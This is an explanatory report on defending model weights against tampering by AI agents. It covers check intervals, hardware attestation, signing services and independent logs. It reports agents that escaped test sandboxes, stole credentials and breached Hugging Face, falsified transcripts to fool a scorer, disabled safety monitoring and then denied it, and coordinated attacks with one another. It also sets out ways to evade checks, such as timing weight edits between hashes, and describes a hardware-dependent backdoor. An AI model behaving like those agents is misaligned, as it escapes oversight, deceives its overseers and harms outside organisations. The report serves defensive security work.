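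More frequent checks shorten this window but use more GPU time. If one check occupies the GPUs for 10 seconds, and the edit comes at a random time and stays in place, the figures are:

| Time between checks | Average altered answers | Most altered answers | GPU time used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90,000 | 180,000 | 0.3% |
| 10 minutes | 15,000 | 30,000 | 1.7% |
| 30 seconds | 750 | 1,500 | 33% |

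An example command in Spoczynski and Melara's paper rechecks a model every 30 seconds. The model's name suggests it has 7 billion weights, which would take far less than 10 seconds to hash. For a model with a trillion weights, rechecking every 10 minutes seems more realistic.

An agent that knows the schedule can avoid it altogether. It could edit the weights at 13:05 and restore them at 13:50, and every check would match. Random timing helps. If checks come at unpredictable times but still average one an hour, the chance of catching an edit that lasts t hours is:

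```
1 − e^(−t)

45 minutes:   1 − e^(−0.75)    =  53%
5 minutes:    1 − e^(−0.083)   =   8%
```

So rehashing detects lasting changes well but brief ones poorly. An agent might need only a brief edit, for example to get one harmful command past a model that reviews other agents' work.

### Other defences for a running model

| Defence | Most useful against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rehashing at intervals | Edits that stay in place | Misses edits undone between checks |
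| Separate serving machines | Agents that run commands or install libraries | Someone still has to maintain the servers |
| Monitoring GPU activity | Edits by unexpected code | Legitimate programs also write to GPU memory |
| Hardware-backed measurement | Tampering from outside the protected system | Trusts whatever runs inside it |
| Comparison with a trusted copy | Edits that change many answers | Misses rare changes |

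Keeping agents off the serving machines should come first, because it prevents edits instead of finding them later. A model that acts as an agent can run its commands on a different machine from the one that holds its weights. An agent that manages deployment can add or restart servers through a control service, without command-line access to any of them. The company also has to review the libraries that the serving program imports, because an agent could use them to get its code onto the serving machines.

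Monitoring is meant to identify the code behind each piece of GPU work. Stojaczyk and Tinoco traced the edit in their demonstration to the library that made it, and they are also working on detecting the change in the weights. They haven't published false-alarm rates for busy production servers. Those rates matter because a GPU writes to its memory constantly.

In hardware-backed measurement, the processor records a hash of the software it starts and signs it with a key built into the chip. Another machine can check this signed hash before releasing the weights. The processor also isolates the protected system's memory, so even root on the host machine can't write to it. Spoczynski and Melara planned to extend this protection to the GPU with a new Intel technology, but it wasn't ready for their 2025 prototype. NVIDIA has a confidential-computing mode that reserves whole GPUs for one protected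 system, which would also prevent the GPU sharing that the attack in Lin and colleagues' 2025 paper relied on. These protections don't stop an agent working inside the protected system.

*SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and checks the weights every time the chip reads them from memory. The design hides small check values in the lowest bits of the weights and holds back results until the checks pass. An agent without the secret key couldn't write new weights that pass. In tests on a model with half a billion weights, the checks added 0.41% to the running time, compared with 1.95% for a more conventional design. This approach would leave almost no time to change the weights between the check and their use, but it needs new circuits in the chip, and so far it exists only as a tested design.

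The company can compare the model with a trusted copy without special hardware. It reruns a random 1% of real requests on a copy that agents can't reach and compares the answers. In the hourly example, that is 1,800 of 180,000 requests. If an edit changes one answer in 1,000, the chance of finding at least one changed answer within the hour is 83%. If it changes one in 100,000, the chance is only 2%. Unlike tests with prepared prompts, this method can catch a backdoor whose trigger the company doesn't know, provided users or other agents set it off often enough. Both copies have to round numbers in the same way, or their answers will differ even if nobody has edited the model.

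### When the hash is supposed to change

Many routine steps change a model's bytes on purpose. Compression is the most common. In this simplified example, it replaces each weight with a small whole number and a shared step size:

```
original weight    0.372
step size          0.05
stored number      0.372 / 0.05 = 7.44, rounded to 7
weight in use      7 × 0.05 = 0.35
```

Converting a checkpoint creates a new file that the original signature doesn't cover. A provenance record that links the new file to the original is only as trustworthy as the conversion service that signed it. If the conversion is reproducible, a second machine that the agent can't use can provide better evidence by running an approved copy of the conversion program on the original weights. If its output has the same hash as the new file, nothing besides the conversion has changed the file.

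This is much easier than replaying training, because simple rounding treats each weight separately and gives the same result on most machines. More elaborate compression methods adjust the weights using sample text, so the second machine needs the same text and settings, and perhaps the same type of GPU, to reproduce their results. SILK's check values depend on a secret key, so only someone with the key could repeat that conversion.

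Adapters need their own records. Red Hat (2026) describes a drug company that adds an adapter to a well-tested open model. The adapter is 35 MB and took one GPU and 270 examples to train, but it contains a hidden instruction. If the server keeps the adapter separate, the base model's hash still matches. If the server merges the adapter into the weights, the hash changes and the company needs a new reference hash for the merged weights. In either case, the release record should list the hashes of both the base model and the adapter, so that an agent can't add or swap an adapter unnoticed.

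### The same weights on different hardware

A model can behave differently on two machines even when its weight files match exactly. In *Weight2Shell* (November 2026), researchers at the security company CertiK connected Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to an altered open model and typed "hello Mr Andersen". The model opened the Calculator app when it ran on a Mac, but only replied politely when it ran on an NVIDIA A100. The weight files on the two machines had the same SHA-256 hash.

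The difference came from how the two machines handled extremely small numbers. When the researchers doubled 4,096 values of about 10⁻³⁹ on each machine, the A100 got every answer right, while the Mac returned zero every time. The researchers then trained the model so that this difference determined whether it asked to run a command.

This was a deliberate backdoor, and there is no sign that ordinary models change so sharply between machines. But an agent that trains or converts a model could use the same trick to make the model pass a safety test on one type of chip and misbehave on another. Rehashing the weights would find nothing, because nobody changes them after approval. Comparing the model with a trusted copy on the same type of chip would also find nothing, because both would misbehave in the same way.

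CertiK advises auditing a model on the system where it will run. A signed test result should therefore list the chip and the serving software as well as the model's hash, and a server with a different setup should not accept that result as a pass. Companies that serve one model on several kinds of chips would have to repeat the safety tests on each kind.

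## Who controls the keys, the checks and the logs?

Every protection described so far depends on keeping some part of the system out of the agent's control. An agent that can sign with the company's key, edit the reference hash or disable the checking program can get an altered model accepted. If it can also rewrite the log, people may never discover the change.

The usual answer is to divide control of the keys, the checks and the logs so that no single account has all three. CoSAI argues that attackers who want to hide their involvement would then have to compromise several parties, such as the system that produces the model and the system that signs it.

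### Keys that an agent can't copy

If a company stores its private key in an ordinary file, any program that can read the file can copy the key. The copy works on any machine until the company replaces the key and configures its servers to reject the old one. A hardware security module, a device that creates the key internally and signs what it receives, prevents this by never releasing the key.

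An agent that takes over a machine connected to the device can still request signatures, but only while it has access. The device can also count the signatures it makes. If it has made 412 and the company's records account for only 409, the other three need investigating. An agent that had stolen the key could sign on its own machine, and the device would not count those signatures.

The list of public keys that servers trust needs protection too, or an agent could add a key of its own.

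### A signing service that takes requests

A hardware device signs whatever it receives, so something else has to decide which models deserve a signature. In the weakest design, the training job sends a hash and gets back a signature. A safer service lets the job ask for a signature on, say, step 120,000 of run 7, and then does the rest itself:

1. It confirms that the job's account may make this request.
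2. It reads the files from storage and builds the manifest.
3. It compares the provenance record and test results with the company's release rules.
4. It sends the manifest's hash to the hardware device for signing.
5. It logs the signature before returning it.

The job can't choose the hash, change the rules or skip the log. But the service still relies on the provenance record and the test results, and an agent may control the systems that produce them.

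### A valid signature on a bad checkpoint

Suppose an agent maintains the pipeline that compresses approved models for release. The safety-trained model has the hash `e93d`, and compression alone would produce a file with the hash `52f8`. The agent adds a few lines of code to the pipeline to edit some weights as well, so the output has the hash `c3f9`. The pipeline records `e93d` as the parent and requests a signature.

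The signing service finds an approved parent, an authorised account and a complete set of files, so it signs the altered model. The production server then finds a valid signature and a matching hash, and loads the model.

| Protection | Would it catch the altered model? |
|---|---|
| Key held in hardware | No, the agent never needed the key |
| Reference hash stored separately | No, the company recorded it from the altered file |
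| Log of signatures | No, the entry looks like an ordinary release |
| Safety tests on `c3f9` | Only if the edit affects the answers tested |
| Repeating the compression on another machine | Yes, the result is `52f8` |

The agent must have no access to the second machine, and the signing service should require that machine's result before signing. If the agent controls a training job instead, the equivalent check is to replay the job, which takes far more compute.

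### Keeping the hashes and checks separate

The company should store reference hashes under a different account from the weights. The release service can add hashes there but not change them, and production servers can only read them.

The checking program needs the same separation. If it runs on a server that the agent administers, the agent can replace it with a program that always reports a match. Asking the server for a hash doesn't help, because the server could send the approved hash and load a different file. A separate system should read the files itself and be able to stop the model from loading, for example by withholding the key that decrypts the weights.

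A missing result has to block the model, or the agent could get past the check by crashing the checker. Submitting a deliberately altered checkpoint from time to time is also worthwhile, because if it passes, someone or something has broken the check.

### Logs that someone else watches

An append-only log, like the one Sigstore uses, refuses changes to old entries, but an agent that controls its server might still rewrite them. An independent monitor therefore keeps its own record of the log's size and root hash:

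```
Monday     100 entries    root 4f2a
Tuesday    130 entries    root b81c
```

On Tuesday the monitor requests proof that the first 100 entries still produce the root `4f2a`. If an agent has rewritten entry 57, the server can't provide that proof. Because the log is a Merkle tree, the proof needs only about 20 hashes for a log of a million entries.

A compromised log server could show the monitor one log and the production servers another. Several monitors can catch this by comparing the roots they received. Whoever watches the log for unexpected entries, such as a signature that matches no planned release, also needs the authority to stop the model.

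### Approval by a second person

For production models, a second person should approve the exact hash before the release service accepts it. Agents often work under engineers' accounts, so a click on "approve" doesn't prove that a person clicked. Requiring a security key that works only when someone touches it gives better evidence. But an agent that controls the approver's laptop could still display one hash and submit another, so the approver should read the hash on a separate device.

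The approver also needs the results of the independent rebuild and the safety tests, because 64 characters reveal nothing about what the model does.

### The July 2026 intrusion as a test

Several of these ideas were tested when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. They were supposed to stay inside isolated virtual computers.

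On June 26 the agents gained administrator control of an internal store that supplied them with software packages. OpenAI cut off that access on July 5 and 6, but from July 8 the agents used a separate flaw to reach the internet. Between July 11 and 13 they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, gained administrator-level access to a cluster and downloaded four private code repositories.

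The agents obtained valid administrator credentials for OpenAI's package store on three occasions, and hardware would have helped with only some of them:

| Date | What happened | Would a key held in hardware have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| June 26 | The store accepted a forged credential and issued a valid one | No, the store itself did the signing |
| July 13 | Agents stole the signing key and made their own credential | Partly: they couldn't have copied the key, but might have requested signatures while inside |
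| July 19 | Agents running on a different model found key material that the earlier agents had left behind | Yes, there would have been no copy to find |

With the stolen signing key, the agents could make new administrator credentials whenever they needed them, so deleting their accounts would not have kept them out. Agents at Hugging Face also forged a credential with stolen signing material and used it to download a private file. These keys signed credentials, not weights, but a company that stored its model-signing key in the same way would expose it to the same theft.

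In another attack on the package store, an agent got the store to save the agent's own software image under a trusted image's name. OpenAI found no evidence that any other job ran the substitute. A job that requested the trusted image by hash could have detected the swap.

Separation also failed for stored passwords and keys. On July 19, agents read 956 secrets from one OpenAI service, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Different systems had different credentials, but a single break-in exposed them all. The monitoring tool had raised an alert about two hours and 40 minutes earlier, and OpenAI began stopping the test runs about five and a half hours after the alert.

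An earlier alert had less effect. On June 27 the tool flagged suspicious network activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. An independent monitor had detected the agents' activity early, but the people who received its warning didn't recognise how serious it was.

### False entries in the agents' own records

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 transcripts from the incident. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that in about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record of their actions by making it look as if they had run one command when they had run another.

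The agents wanted to fool an automated scorer that they believed would read the transcripts. They could edit log files inside their own sandboxes, but some of them realised that these weren't the real transcripts. By July 13 they had found no way to rewrite earlier entries in the real ones. Wijk and colleagues couldn't rule out that the agents did so later, when they had more access to OpenAI's systems.

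Keeping the main record outside the sandboxes therefore protected old entries, at least up to July 13, but didn't ensure that new ones were true. A log of training or signing has the same weakness if it records whatever the agent's machine reports, so the system that carries out an action should write the log entry itself.

OpenAI said that none of the attempts it saw to falsify commands had affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. This is hard to reconcile with the outside investigators' account unless those logs differ from the transcripts the investigators received.

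### Did the agents alter any weights?

Neither company has reported any altered weights. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) says the company found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users host on the site). It is more definite about the company's container images and published packages, which it describes as "verified clean".

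Hugging Face didn't explain in that disclosure how it verified the packages or whether it compared any models with reference hashes. It said it used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruders, reconstruct the timeline and separate real damage from decoys. Its finding about the models probably rests at least partly on that analysis. Finding no evidence of tampering in a log is weaker assurance than a hash comparison, because it depends on the log being complete.

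The agents had some of the access they would have needed. They had found 14 users' credentials with write access to Hugging Face, which would normally let the holder upload new versions of those users' models. They also changed a private code repository and got Hugging Face's automated build system to run their code, although the change never reached a release.

The agents may have done so little damage because they held back. According to Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agents made every destructive request to the company's cloud services as a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out. They were looking for a way to cheat on a test and had no obvious reason to alter models. The outcome is therefore poor evidence that Hugging Face's protections would have stopped an agent that tried to alter models.

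Earlier cheating had already affected weights through training. OpenAI found that, while the model mainly responsible was being trained, agents had earned rewards for cheating and for probing systems they weren't supposed to use. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program broke into where the program was stored and copied it. Training reinforced this behaviour, so the agents' actions shaped later checkpoints without anyone editing a weight file directly, and the hashes and signatures on those checkpoints would still have been valid.

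### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI shut down the family of internal research models that had driven most of the intrusion and moved their checkpoints to restricted storage. It removed the copies it could find from their original locations and began replacing the encryption keys. By July 23 staff had reported that all work with these models had stopped, but on July 29 the company found another checkpoint from the family still in use. A complete set of provenance records would have made that checkpoint easier to find.

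In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 2026), OpenAI announced tighter control of access to weights and clearer rules on who can stop a run or approve restarting it. It also added network controls meant to stay in place even if an agent takes over a machine.

OpenAI now requires that models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol have their written reasoning monitored in all training and evaluations where they use tools. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

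These changes are mainly meant to contain agents and detect misbehaviour. OpenAI's published plan doesn't mention signing checkpoints or comparing them with reference hashes. Better containment would reduce the chance that an agent reaches the weights, but if one did, the company would still need a way to tell which checkpoints were intact.

### Agents that switched off monitoring

In October 2026 OpenAI reported two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its internal safety monitoring. The agents, which ran on GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, disabled alerts and removed a safety monitor during coding tasks (Radar Digital, *OpenAI agents disable internal safety mechanisms*, 2026). One agent later denied weakening the monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI strengthened its protections but couldn't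 fully explain the behaviour.

OpenAI didn't consider these cases among its most severe, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026). But they are at least as instructive for protecting weights as the July break-in, because the agents apparently needed no stolen key or new software flaw. A coding agent told to fix a slow or failing deployment could remove the signature check in much the same way, especially if the check is a few lines in a file the agent maintains.

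Companies can guard against this by requiring a person to approve any change to the checks and by having a separate system raise an alarm when an expected result doesn't arrive. The agent's denial also shows why investigators should rely on an independent log rather than ask the agent what it did.

### When agents run the checks too

Supporters of separating these duties can point out that most of the failures above came from not separating them. Agents could read signing keys, share passwords and change monitoring that should have been outside their control. The July agents did find new flaws in the software around them, but breaking into a training cluster, a signing service and an independent log would be much harder for an agent than breaking into a single system.

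Sceptics reply that companies will also hand those separate systems to agents. This has already begun. Hugging Face used agents to investigate the break-in, and Wijk and colleagues had to delegate much of their analysis to agents they called "often-unreliable". OpenAI is building tools that use its own models to test its security, and eventually wants severe alerts to trigger a shutdown without human involvement.

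Two agents with separate accounts may not provide two independent checks. Suppose each agent misses 10% of bad changes. If their misses are independent, 1% of bad changes will get past both. But if the second agent is a copy of the first and misses 80% of the changes that the first missed, 8% will get past both.

They might also cooperate. The July agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Before the attack on Hugging Face, 533 of them had been active on their message board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of those quickly joined in. One agent hesitated because it thought the attack was unauthorised, then continued after another agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. Some agents refused, so a second agent's judgement has some value, but it can't replace a person's approval.

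The sceptics are probably right that agents will do much of the work around these systems, but that doesn't mean agents have to control them. Comparing hashes, verifying signatures and enforcing a release rule require no judgement, so a small conventional program can do all three. Such a program should rarely need changing, and people can review each change. Agents are more useful for work that requires judgement, such as looking for odd entries in a log or testing a model's behaviour.

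A company can let those agents block a release but not approve one. A misaligned or mistaken agent could then delay a good model, which would be expensive, but it couldn't release a bad one by itself. The person who gives the approval should see the original test results and hashes, because relying only on an agent's summary would in effect let the agent decide.
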